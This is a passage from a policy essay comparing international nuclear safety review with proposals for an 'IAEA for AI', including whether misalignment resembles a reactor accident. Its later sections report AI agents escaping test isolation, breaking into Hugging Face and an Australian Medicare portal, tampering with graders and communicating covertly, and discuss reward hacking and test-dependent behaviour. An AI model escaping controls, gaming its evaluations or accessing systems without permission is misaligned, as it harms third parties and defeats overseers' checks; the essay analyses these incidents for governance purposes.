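The Government of Japan submitted its next CNS report, *National Report of Japan for the Fifth Review Meeting*, in September 2010. The report claimed that the country "has ensured implementation" of the convention, including its rules on the regulator. NISA, the regulator, had prepared the report, so it was vouching for itself. The report presented an inspection system introduced in 2009 as progress, but NISA had begun work on it in 2005, before the IRRS team arrived, and it did not give inspectors the free access that the team had asked for.

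Other governments had until the review meeting in April 2011 to examine the report, but the accident happened in March, so this review came too late to help. But Japan had submitted four earlier reports, and the rest of the world had not learned from those reviews how weak Japan's regulator was. Hibbs concluded in hindsight that Japan had not met the convention's standards on the independence of regulators or the safe siting of plants.

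Japan's parliament chartered its first independent commission, NAIIC (2012), to investigate the Fukushima Daiichi accident. Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident* quotes the commission's finding that NISA told operators they need not consider a station blackout, in which a plant loses its normal and backup power, because one was unlikely and other measures were in place. NISA then asked the operators to write the report explaining why. After the tsunami, a station blackout led to the meltdowns.

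NISA had ignored several requests for this information, and the commission obtained it only by using its legal power to demand it. An IRRS team has no such power. The team that visited in 2007 praised the "open, transparent and learning attitude" of NISA's staff. It may well have been right about the people it met, but it had no way to find out what they were leaving out.

In fairness to the team, the IAEA described IRRS in the same report as "neither an inspection nor an audit" but a way for regulators to learn from one another. A six-day visit on those terms was unlikely to expose collusion between a regulator and the companies it regulated. It would be a mistake to treat the result as a certificate, but the report's wording made this easy, because the first of its three main findings was that Japan had a comprehensive legal framework for nuclear safety.

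### The same advice to a different regulator

A common complaint about invited review missions is that hosts want approval more than advice. NISA's record fits this complaint, since it accepted a review that praised it, did not act on an important recommendation, and then told other governments that all was well.

But Japan's next regulator behaved differently. The Nuclear Regulation Authority replaced NISA in 2012 and received its first IRRS mission in January 2016. The team's leader, Philippe Jamet, had given the closing remarks at the 2007 mission as an IAEA official. This time he told reporters that inspectors "should be allowed to go where they want", according to Claims Journal. The team's final report again criticised inspections as reactive and inflexible, and said inspectors still lacked free access.

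This time the head of the regulator publicly accepted the criticism. Within about a week of receiving the final report, the regulator's commissioners decided to give inspectors more discretion and free access to plants (Insurance Journal, 2016). A follow-up team visited in January 2020 (IAEA, *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Mission to Japan*, 2020) and concluded that Japan had strengthened its inspections (World Nuclear News, *IAEA notes strengthened safety inspections in Japan*).

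Japan did not act on the advice reviewers first gave it in 2007 until more than 12 years later, after a triple meltdown and the creation of a new regulator. The advice had changed very little, but the new regulator wanted to use it. An outsider reading the 2007 report could not have known that the old regulator did not want to use it.

### Davis-Besse

INPO reviews plants far more often and more closely than an IRRS team reviews a regulator, so it should be harder to mislead. The Davis-Besse plant on Lake Erie is the best-known test of this. Over several years, cooling water containing boric acid leaked through a cracked nozzle in the lid of the reactor vessel, and the acid ate a football-sized hole through about six inches of steel. When workers found the hole in March 2002, only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick was holding back the high-pressure water inside. The plant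 stayed shut for two years.

The staff had seen signs of the leak long before. They had found rusty deposits on the lid at an earlier refuelling, and they had to keep changing clogged filters in the reactor building. The managers got used to these problems instead of finding the cause, which is the kind of failure peer reviewers are supposed to be good at noticing.

INPO's reviewers may have missed the problem, or they may have raised it and the company did too little. In the first case INPO would need sharper reviewers, and in the second it would need to put more pressure on the company. Either way, people living near the plant would have heard nothing from INPO.

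The NRC, which has legal powers, did not prevent the damage either. In 2001 it wanted plants of this type to check their nozzles for cracks by the end of the year, but it let Davis-Besse keep running until February 2002. So the case is weak evidence that compulsory inspection works better than peer review. INPO later sent the lessons to other plants, which is the part of its job it does best.

### Copies in other industries

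The chemical industry had a similar reason to regulate itself. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. Four years later the industry's main American trade association started Responsible Care, a programme of shared principles and codes of practice on matters such as pollution and accident prevention, and required all its members to join.

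King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether Responsible Care had worked. American factories have to report their toxic emissions to the government every year, so they could compare the programme's members with chemical companies outside it, which nobody can do for INPO. The study found that members were not cutting their pollution faster than the others, and seemed to be cutting it more slowly.

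King and Lenox blamed the lack of penalties. In the years they studied, a company could sign the principles, benefit from the better reputation and change very little, because no outside reviewer had to check its plants. Members shared an interest in avoiding another Bhopal, but each could leave the expensive work to the others. The association later required outside audits.

The programme covered more than pollution, and companies may have tried harder to prevent explosions and large leaks, which are more likely to hurt the whole industry. The result is still evidence that a frightening accident and shared principles are not enough.

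The oil industry came closer to copying INPO. After an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers in 2010, a presidential commission recommended that oil companies create their own safety institute. It insisted that the institute be separate from the American Petroleum Institute (API), because the API lobbies for the industry and had often opposed stricter rules.

In 2011 the API set up the Center for Offshore Safety within its own organisation. The centre shares lessons between companies and sets standards for auditing how they manage safety, but specialist firms that it accredits do most of the audits, rather than staff on loan from competitors. The oil companies also adopted the audits without the pressure that utilities face from INPO's scores, through insurance premiums and the yearly meeting of chief executives.

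## What do calls for an IAEA for AI ask for?

Most people who call for an "IAEA for AI" want a single body that would set safety standards, inspect developers and sometimes stop dangerous projects. The IAEA does some of these things under binding agreements, does others only when a government invites it, and doesn't do the rest. So people who cite its inspections as a precedent often want something its inspectors have never done.

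### OpenAI's proposal of 2023

The best-known call for an IAEA for AI is OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. By "superintelligence" they meant AI far more capable than humans. They expected the world to need "something like an IAEA" with authority over every project above a certain level of capability or computing power. Projects below that level would not need licences or audits.

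| What OpenAI wanted the body to do | The closest thing the IAEA does | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspect systems** | Inspects nuclear material and facilities | Binding on states without nuclear weapons |
| **Require audits** | Audits the accounts of nuclear material; reviews how a plant or regulator works | Binding for the accounts; by invitation for the reviews |
| **Test compliance with safety standards** | Compares a plant or regulator with its safety standards | By invitation |
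| **Restrict deployment** | Nothing; national regulators license reactors | None |
| **Restrict levels of security** | Advises states on protecting material and plants | By invitation |
| **Track computing power and energy use** | Tracks uranium and plutonium | Binding on states without nuclear weapons |

Even the IAEA's binding powers are weaker than the comparison suggests. The IAEA makes its agreements with states, whereas OpenAI wanted a body with authority over individual projects. Under their voluntary offers, the nuclear-weapon states also choose which of their facilities the IAEA may inspect. If an AI agency copied that arrangement, the United States and China, which lead in AI and have the most to inspect, would decide what its inspectors could see.

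OpenAI also suggested that governments or developers might agree to limit how fast AI capabilities grow each year. The IAEA has no similar power to limit growth, and a country under safeguards can build as many reactors as it likes.

The three authors expected all this to happen in stages. Companies would begin by voluntarily adopting parts of what the agency might one day require, and individual countries could then make those parts compulsory. The voluntary step is closer to the founding of INPO than to anything in the IAEA's history.

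### Later proposals

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, worked the idea out in more detail. He described four institutions, which have very different nuclear counterparts:

- **National regulation.** Developers would assess the risks of a large training run before starting it, and might later need government approval to train or release a model. In the nuclear industry this is the work of a national regulator such as the NRC.
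- **An International AI Agency.** It would set standards, monitor compliance and help countries share the benefits of AI. This combines several of the IAEA's jobs.
- **A Secure Chips Agreement.** Members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to countries that the agency had not found compliant. The model is the NPT's rule against nuclear exports that are not under safeguards.
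- **A partnership between the United States, its allies and companies.** It would carry out the largest training runs itself. The closest nuclear precedent is the Baruch Plan of 1946, but that plan was meant to include America's rivals.

Belfield mixes safeguards with safety when he describes the second institution. He calls its standards "safeguards", but they would cover matters such as risk assessments and model testing. He writes that if national AI institutes agreed on the best way to test for a particular danger, the result would be "highly similar to IAEA safeguards for assessing nuclear safety", but IAEA safeguards do not assess nuclear safety. He also describes the IAEA as monitoring the safety of power plants to see that companies and states comply, although the agency's safety missions are voluntary.

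Belfield would have the agency start modestly, by comparing what developers had promised in their safety frameworks with what they did. It could then try remote checks that show whether a chip is in use without revealing what it is computing. Much later, inspectors might visit the largest data centres, perhaps only to check whether anyone had tampered with the monitoring equipment on randomly chosen chips. Belfield thought the agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China. Such an agency could not give the United States and China assurance about each other.

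In July 2026 Accascina, a former UN Development Program official, argued for a UN role inside AI laboratories. He wrote that the UN studies what AI does to society but has no technical staff who can examine a developer's work. Government institutes in Britain and the United States already test frontier models under voluntary agreements, and he asked why the other 191 states should not have the same assurance.

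Accascina cites as his precedent IAEA safeguards, which put technical staff inside nuclear facilities. But he asks for a small UN evaluation unit that developers would invite in, on the same terms they already accept in the UK and the US. This is much closer to an OSART mission than to safeguards, although the UN unit would test models, while an OSART team looks mainly at how people run a plant.

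He answers the objection that the United States and China will not open their laboratories by noting that nuclear safeguards seemed just as impossible in 1953. In his account, the United States and the Soviet Union eventually decided it was better to see each other's work. The history is less encouraging than he suggests, because the NPT exempted both powers from compulsory inspection.

Other writers have asked only for the equivalent of safeguards. War on the Rocks, an American security website, published a plan for a jointly run secretariat that would compare records of chip use with lists of chips and request access if the evidence suggested a breach. The parties would agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and what would follow one.

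The Lowy Institute's September 2026 commentary *AI needs trust* recommends that Australia develop ways to check compliance with an international agreement, such as a cap on the computing power used to train new models. The commentary treats Australia's lack of frontier developers as an advantage, because inspectors from a country with such developers might go easy on their own companies or spy on their rivals. Peer review, by contrast, depends on visitors who do the same job as their hosts and can recognise bad habits.

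### What AI executives told the Security Council

Altman has since asked for something different from OpenAI's 2023 plan. In July 2026 he proposed a US-led forum that would set standards, analyse risks impartially and make AI available to countries and companies that follow the rules, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). He named the IAEA as a model, along with international aviation and financial rules.

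Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic spoke to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. Altman called for international standards, "accurate and speedy" reporting of incidents and secure channels for sharing them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Amodei wanted common standards for testing models, stronger systems for evaluation and verification, and international reporting of serious incidents. He also wanted agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). In these accounts, neither man repeated OpenAI's 2023 call for a body that could restrict deployment.

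Most of these requests resemble the IAEA's safety standards and the 1986 convention on reporting accidents. The weapons ban Amodei calls for is closer to the NPT. "Verification" could mean anything from a voluntary test to inspection with a right of entry.

The day before the meeting, President Trump said he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). At the Council, his adviser Michael Kratsios urged governments to build their own expertise and focus on sharing best practices. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. These were short public statements, but they are more compatible with something like nuclear safety review than with international inspectors.

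### What researchers take from the nuclear comparison

Academic work also focuses on weapons and safeguards. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and sorts them into four subjects: the early years of a powerful technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety regulation.

International review of reactor safety falls between the last two. Writers on domestic regulation look at bodies such as the NRC, while writers on international institutions focus mostly on verification. Hatz's search terms may explain part of this gap, since her examples include "arms control", "IAEA" and "nonproliferation" but not nuclear safety.

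A few of the works do discuss international nuclear safety. One, by Ding, examines American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. It concludes that sharing complex safety technology requires a high degree of trust, because each side may have to expose sensitive information.

Another is Seokki Cha's 2024 article *Towards an international regulatory framework for AI safety*, which looks for lessons in the IAEA's "nuclear safety regulations". Nuclear safety is a better starting point than safeguards for preventing accidents, but the agency's safety standards are not regulations in the usual sense, because no state has to adopt them. Hatz counts Cha among the writers who see useful functions for an AI agency, and also among those who stress how hard it is to monitor software and how large a role private companies play. The difficulty of monitoring software matters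 much less if the agency mostly writes standards and reviews how people work.

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, avoided the argument over whether to copy the whole agency. She took 24 tools that the IAEA's safeguards department uses and looked for an AI version of each. She judged whether it was technically possible, which institutions and political support it would need, and how long it would take. Three of them show the range:

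- The IAEA's Open Source Information System collects news, scientific papers, social media posts and other public material about nuclear activities. Analysts then check the entries. Krawec rated an AI version highly feasible, because researchers could build one without anyone's permission.
- Under the Voluntary Reporting Scheme, states tell the agency more than they have to, for example about trade in uranium ore. AI developers could similarly publish more about their computing power, incidents and outside audits. She rated this as moderately feasible, since it depends on their willingness.
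- A Physical Inventory Listing is an itemised list of all the nuclear material at a site. The AI version would be a confidential list of the hardware in a data centre. She gave this a low rating, because it would need a central authority that could demand the list.

These three example tools become less feasible as they depend more on cooperation or legal power. The easiest could help outsiders notice a new data centre, but it would reveal little about what happens inside. Even the inventory would be only the developer's own declaration until an inspector checked it. Krawec also notes that verification needs an agreed standard to check against, and that no formal standards for verifying AI development exist yet.

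### The objections

In *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, Stewart (2023) argued that states act together only after they reach "consensus around the credibility and definition of a global challenge". He wrote that nuclear weapons met this test, but that nobody had yet established a credible way for AI to destroy the world. Afina and Lewis agreed, contrasting the destruction the world saw at Hiroshima and Nagasaki with the lack of hard evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI.

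This objection applies to safety review, but much more to safeguards. A binding treaty needs most of the important states to agree on the danger, whereas American utilities could start INPO by themselves after Three Mile Island.

Belfield replied that the main governments already agreed to a remarkable extent that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that testing models would provide more evidence. Speakers from several countries at the Security Council meeting treated the danger as real, which partly supports him. But this shared concern has not led to agreement about what to do, as the United States still opposed a global regulator.

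The second common objection, made by Afina and Lewis, is that inspectors cannot trace software as they trace plutonium. This applies only to safeguards. Belfield answered that training a model takes a huge, visible data centre, even if the model itself is software. He estimated that by 2030 the largest training run could use tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power, as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce. He added that many steps in chipmaking depend on only one to three companies, while various sensitive nuclear goods have between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

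AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) disputes that chips are a good substitute for uranium. Smugglers have reportedly taken many advanced Nvidia chips into China, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better algorithms can reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Anyone can copy a model if its developer releases it. Belfield conceded that his plans would make much less sense if developers could train frontier models with less computing power or spread the work over many sites. Counting chips might reveal a very large training run, but it would not control a model that already exists.

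Speed is another problem for applying safeguards to AI. Nuclear safeguards aim to detect a diversion of plutonium within a month, but Brundage wrote in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that some important changes in AI might take hours, minutes or even seconds, although the most dangerous work might take months. He suggested that AI auditors could help human inspectors keep up, but said nobody knew how well this would work.

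*Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) found that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) depends on the Security Council for enforcement, much as the IAEA does. The OPCW suspended some of Syria's privileges in 2021, but Russia blocked tougher measures. Agreements can also fail for political reasons, as when the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018.

Wasil's examples are evidence against safeguards. They are weaker evidence against peer review, which was never meant to punish anyone, though a host can ignore the reviewers' advice just as easily. Wasil still thought that inspectors gave governments valuable information. He also thought that an AI agreement would not need to last forever if it gave researchers enough time to learn how to control advanced systems.

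Several critics of an "IAEA for AI" prefer other models. Afina and Lewis suggested something like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), with audits and risk assessments as companies release products in stages. AI Frontiers also recommends the FDA as a model, along with the international bodies for aviation and telecommunications. An FDA for AI would have more power over a product than the IAEA has over a reactor. The international bodies set standards, so critics who recommend them are recommending work that the IAEA already does for nuclear safety.

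### What the confusion costs

Suppose a UN unit like the one Accascina describes tests a model in March and finds nothing alarming. In June the developer trains a stronger model and does not invite the unit back. Under safeguards, a refusal of access would be a finding that other governments could act on. The UN unit would have no right to complain, and governments that mistook it for an inspectorate might keep trusting the March result. Japan's regulator benefited from a similar mistake after 2007, when people could take a short, friendly review as a certificate.

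The opposite mistake is to treat an unsafe developer as a treaty cheat. Suppose a developer finds its model tampering with safety tests and reports the problem. In a peer review, the developer would get advice and others could learn from the case. Under Belfield's chips agreement, the same report might count as evidence that the country had failed to meet the agency's standards, and the whole country could lose access to advanced chips until it complied. The developer would have a strong reason to hide the problem, and its government would have a reason to help.

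Combining the two could also make a treaty harder to agree on. Governments let inspectors count their plutonium but refused binding safety rules that might have forced them to rebuild reactors. Two rivals might similarly accept a count of their chips but reject a treaty that also let foreigners decide whether their developers' safety work was good enough.

### The case for joining the functions

There are still good reasons to have one agency do both. In the nuclear industry, an inspector can't learn from counting plutonium whether a reactor is likely to melt down. The two jobs overlap more in AI, because a government might agree to limit training partly to avoid losing control of a model. Checking that the other side keeps to the limit would then also be a safety measure.

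The two jobs may also need the same access. Someone testing a model for dangerous behaviour and someone checking compliance with a treaty might both want to see the training records and visit the data centre. Belfield expects developers to object if different bodies keep asking them for the same information. Krawec adds that the IAEA's strength comes from comparing information from different sources. A safety reviewer might, for example, find a training run that the developer had not declared.

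But if the reviewer reports that run, the next developer will be more careful about what it shows visitors. Like INPO, an AI agency could keep its advice confidential and report only the breaches that the parties defined beforehand.

The IAEA's Statute originally gave safety and safeguards work to the same inspectors. The agency now handles the two through separate departments, under separate agreements and with different rules about who can read the results. An AI agency could also do both jobs this way, as long as developers knew before each visit whether its staff were coming to advise them or to check on them.

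## Is AI misalignment more like a reactor accident or weapons diversion?

Misalignment is like a reactor accident in that no developer wants it and its causes lie mostly in how people design, train and supervise a model. But unlike a reactor, a model may behave well in a test and badly elsewhere. A rival government also has reason to worry if a developer succeeds in making a powerful model obedient, because the model's owner could use it against that government.

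| | Reactor accident | Diversion | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Does anyone intend it?** | No | Yes, the state | Not the developer, though the model may work persistently towards an end that nobody gave it |
| **Who gains?** | Nobody gains from the accident, but an owner may save money by neglecting safety | The state that wants a bomb | Nobody gains from losing control, but a developer may get ahead by skipping precautions |
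| **Whom does it harm?** | The plant's workers and neighbours first | Rival states | The developer, its users, or strangers whose computers the model can reach |
| **Who might hide it?** | The operator or the regulator | The state | The developer, and possibly the model |
| **How does the harm cross borders?** | Wind and water carry radioactive material | The state threatens or attacks others | The model reaches foreign computers over the internet |
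| **Can outsiders measure the danger?** | Partly, from known physics and decades of operating records | Yes, in kilograms of nuclear material | Only in part, by counting how often a model misbehaves in particular tests |

### The case for calling it an accident

Developers have good reasons of their own to prevent misalignment. A model that ignores its instructions makes a poor product or weapon, and it may damage the developer's own computers first. The IAEA's Board relied on the same kind of self-interest when it trusted governments to run small research reactors safely.

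Misalignment also has the kinds of causes that peer reviewers look for. Engineers train a model by setting it a huge number of tasks and rewarding good results, so a badly designed task can teach it a bad habit. For example, if copying the answer earns the reward, the model learns to copy. People must check the tasks, read the warnings from monitoring software and decide when to stop a test, and haste or poor organisation can spoil any of this work.

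Other developers can help because they train their models in broadly similar ways. An engineer who has seen a model tamper with its tests at one company will know where to look for the same problem at another.

Research on industrial disasters also supports the comparison. After Three Mile Island, the sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of "normal accidents", which holds that some systems will have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. These systems are complex, so their parts affect one another in ways the operators cannot see. They are also tightly coupled, with no slack between the parts, so one failure quickly leads to another. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open while a control room light suggested it had closed, and the operators cut back the cooling water the reactor needed.

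In *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, Maas (2018) argued that many uses of AI may be even more prone to such accidents than nuclear power. Nobody can fully explain how a large neural network reaches a decision, and it may act too fast for a person to step in. Operators of other technologies learn from near misses, but Maas warned that it may be unclear what a near miss looks like with AI. He was writing about narrower systems, such as trading programs and military software, but opacity and speed are at least as much of a problem with today's AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves.

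The theory also suggests that peer review has limits. Extra protections add parts that can fail, and operators who trust them may take more risks. Reviewers who always advised a developer to add another monitor might not make its systems much safer. Maas recommended making systems easier to understand, limiting how fast or independently they act outside their intended setting, and sharing incident reports, all of which peer reviewers could also recommend.

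But Maas thought companies might not share such reports, for fear of revealing how their systems work. He expected rivals to exchange lessons in fields such as healthcare and transport, where everyone wants safe and reliable operation, but not on a battlefield. Frontier developers fall in between. A disaster at one could turn the public against them all, as it did with American nuclear utilities, but they compete for customers much more directly than the utilities did.

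### How competition causes accidents

An accident can still be somebody's fault. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* placed negligent but unintended disasters between accidents and misuse. Another, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, noted that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Fukushima was an accident in the same sense, since Japan's regulator had told operators they did not need to plan for the loss of all power.

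Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that the categories "accident" and "misuse" both focus too much on whoever made the last mistake. They added a third category, structural risk, which comes from the incentives and competition around a technology.

Their example is a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. At first people blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that frequent braking would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their project.

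A peer reviewer might have caught this by asking which safety systems the engineers had disabled, but could not have removed the pressure on them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that when the danger is structural, changing one party's behaviour may do little to reduce it. If one AI developer delays a model to follow its reviewers' advice, a less careful competitor may release one first. A government can impose the same rules on both if they are in its country, but no authority can do this for developers in rival countries.

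More work on safety could increase the danger. Hatz describes Stafford and colleagues' mathematical model of a technology race, in which investment in safety can encourage competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. The same study found that a race is particularly dangerous when the competitors are closely matched. A review that made competing developers more confident without slowing them down might also encourage earlier deployment.

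### The case for calling it diversion

A race can also give a developer something to hide. Suppose its tests show that a new model sometimes evades its controls, and that fixing this would take three months. The developer might release the model anyway and keep the results secret. It would not want an accident, but much like a state that diverts plutonium, it would be knowingly putting other people at risk for its own benefit and concealing that it had done so.

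But governments have also hidden nuclear accidents, as the Soviet Union did with the Kyshtym explosion. Secrecy and cost-cutting make safety harder to review, but an accident under those conditions is still different from deliberately diverting material to weapons.

A better argument for the diversion comparison is that a powerful model doing exactly what its owner wants could help the owner attack a rival. Wasil gives the example of a country that tells an AI system to develop new biological weapons or cyberweapons, and he distinguishes this deliberate misuse from the danger that AI escapes human control. Preventing misalignment reduces the danger of losing control but does nothing to prevent misuse, and it may make the model more useful to an attacker.

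An invented example shows how a rival government might add up the two dangers. Suppose it sees a 10% chance that a foreign developer will lose control of a model, with disastrous results. If the developer keeps control, the rival sees a 20% chance that the model's owner will use it in an equally disastrous attack. The total chance of disaster is:

0.10 + (0.90 × 0.20) = 0.28, or 28%

Then a safety review halves the chance that the developer loses control:

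0.05 + (0.95 × 0.20) = 0.24, or 24%

The developer has halved the danger it worries about most, but the total danger to the rival has fallen by only a seventh. About four-fifths of the remaining danger comes from a deliberate attack using an obedient model. If the rival expected such an attack to do more than five times as much harm as a loss of control, the safety improvement would leave the rival worse off.

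Making a nuclear power station safer does not give its owner a better bomb, so governments can improve one another's reactors with less risk of strengthening a rival's weapons. The closest nuclear comparison to AI alignment is a permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents people from arming a warhead without permission. The lock may reassure a rival, but the owner can still fire the warhead.

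Some strategists expect rivals to treat advanced AI as they would a weapons programme. Hatz describes a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues in which countries would be deterred from seeking dominance through superintelligence because others could attack their AI infrastructure. A favourable safety review would do little to reassure a government that feared a rival was seeking such dominance. That fear makes much more sense for very powerful models that a government could direct than for an ordinary commercial chatbot.

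### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had tried to isolate the tests from the internet, but the models, working as agents, got around its controls. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the test answers.

In a technical report that August, OpenAI called the agents' actions "unintended". Hugging Face's investigation also found no intent to do damage, and one of its employees concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). The case still fits the definition of misalignment, because OpenAI wanted to measure the models' skill and the agents pursued the answers instead.

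OpenAI traced much of the behaviour to the design of its tests and training. No model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some may have been impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's systems.

Earlier training had also rewarded cheating. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and earned the reward. OpenAI found that such cheating increased during the training that led up to the incident.

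Staff had several chances to notice the problem. In late May, one team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. They replaced the service and fixed the flaw, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders of incident response did not yet understand that agents were communicating with one another.

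This resembles the Davis-Besse case, in which staff kept changing clogged filters without finding out why they clogged. It also has features of a normal accident, because impossible tasks, unknown software flaws and agents that shared their discoveries combined in a way nobody had foreseen. OpenAI called it a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". But it also said its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. If so, the accident was avoidable, and normal accident theory, which treats accidents as inevitable, would understate the company's responsibility.

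Most of this account comes from OpenAI. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published a separate analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their analysis therefore left out the warnings in May and June, which matter most for judging how well the company managed safety.

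### The Medicare break-in and the delay

A few weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages released in parliament. The break-in happened on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security staff had recorded it by 12 August, after the Hugging Face incident led the company to search its old test runs. They told the Australian government on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, by emailing an address for security tip-offs from the public. Officials noticed the email a day and a half later, and the news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's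 office.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had learned it was "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. Asked why OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers, he said staff had seen the break-in as "a technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

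His explanation is plausible. OpenAI found the break-in itself, and its email offered the Australians a briefing and supporting evidence. A state that diverts plutonium does not do this. But until the email arrived, the Australian government had no way to tell whether OpenAI was being slow or secretive, or even to know that it should ask.

A deadline like the one in nuclear safety rules could remedy slow reporting. In 1960, the IAEA gave projects it assisted 48 hours to report major incidents. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI would support mandatory disclosure. He also said that new monitoring had enabled OpenAI to tell the government of New South Wales about a more recent break-in within 48 hours.

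The same hearing showed how one developer can learn from another's accident. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic said that after the Hugging Face incident, it searched hundreds of millions of records of its own models' work for similar break-ins at Australian government websites and found none. Anthropic could not have known to run this search if OpenAI had kept the incident quiet.

These incidents caused limited harm, and they do not fully resolve Stewart's objection that the path from AI to a global catastrophe is unclear. But they show that a model can harm people in another country without anyone intending it. The harm reached Australia, which is far enough from the United States that it might have escaped the effects of a reactor accident there.

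### Why a model is harder to inspect than a reactor

A model's behaviour can change with its instructions, its tools and the time it has to work, whereas a cracked pipe stays cracked during an inspection. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI repeated some tests with the instructions and supporting software used in its public products. In these preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to break into systems could fall more than a hundredfold.

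This is good news for customers but a problem for reviewers. Suppose a model attempts a break-in in 10% of runs under research conditions and in 0.1% under product conditions. If a reviewer watches 100 runs under product conditions, the chance of seeing no break-in attempts is:

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90, or 90%

In 100 runs under research conditions, the reviewer would expect about ten. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a review limited to public products could have missed it.

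OpenAI's experiments changed the models' working conditions, so they do not show that the models behaved better because they recognised a test. But OpenAI did find that models had tried to mislead the software that graded their work, for example by tampering with their outputs. The models stated this aim openly in their written reasoning, and OpenAI saw little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. A reviewer who could read the reasoning could therefore have learned a great deal. A more capable model might not leave such clear evidence.

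Accident statistics are also less useful for AI than for reactors. Engineers understand how a reactor heats up and how its steel wears out, and they can use records from many similar plants to estimate how often a pump and its backup will both fail. OpenAI's agents found software flaws that nobody knew about, whereas a pump does not search for weaknesses in its backup. A developer may replace a model within months, and the old model's record may be of little use in predicting how the new one will behave.

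Safeguards do not solve this problem, because no physical material in a data centre shows how misaligned a model is. Even a full count of chips would not show whether a model will cheat or whom its owner plans to use it against.

### Which parts of the danger suit safety review

Safety review works best on problems that the developer also wants to solve. Before July 2026, visitors from other companies could have asked OpenAI how it identified impossible tasks, how often its training rewarded cheating, and who could stop a test after an alert. OpenAI would have had good reason to answer honestly, because weaknesses in these areas led its own agents to attack its systems.

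Reviewers can also check whether a developer tests its models under a wide enough range of conditions. They should be much more cautious about declaring a particular model safe, because good testing makes a developer more likely to find dangerous behavior but does not prove there is none.

Incident reporting needs a firmer rule than an invitation to reviewers, because the developer may be embarrassed or afraid of losing business, and the victim may not know that anything has happened. A legal deadline would make clear when a delay became a breach, which the Australian government could not easily say in September.

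Peer review is poorly suited to stopping a race, or to showing how a government will use a model that follows instructions. Both require an agreement between rivals. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought such agreements would need a shared definition of the problem, agreed limits, technical ways to monitor them and credible penalties. These requirements are much closer to safeguards than to peer review, although inspectors would still need to find something they could measure.

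## Would military exemptions leave the most important AI work unreviewed?

Military exemptions could leave the most important AI work unreviewed, because a frontier developer may supply the same model to civil and military customers. Nuclear treaties exempt military work by leaving out whole reactors, ships and stores of waste. If an AI review exempted every model that an armed force uses, it might miss most of what a large developer does. Exempting only what the military does with a model would leave most of the development work open to reviewers.

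### Military reactors and waste

The CNS applies to "nuclear installations" (Article 3), which Article 2 defines as land-based civil nuclear power plants and the storage and treatment facilities on the same site that directly serve them. This leaves out submarine reactors and reactors that make plutonium for weapons, as well as civil research reactors and enrichment plants. In 1995 the US State Department justified the narrow scope by saying that civil power plants pose the greatest risk, because they hold so much energy and radioactive material.

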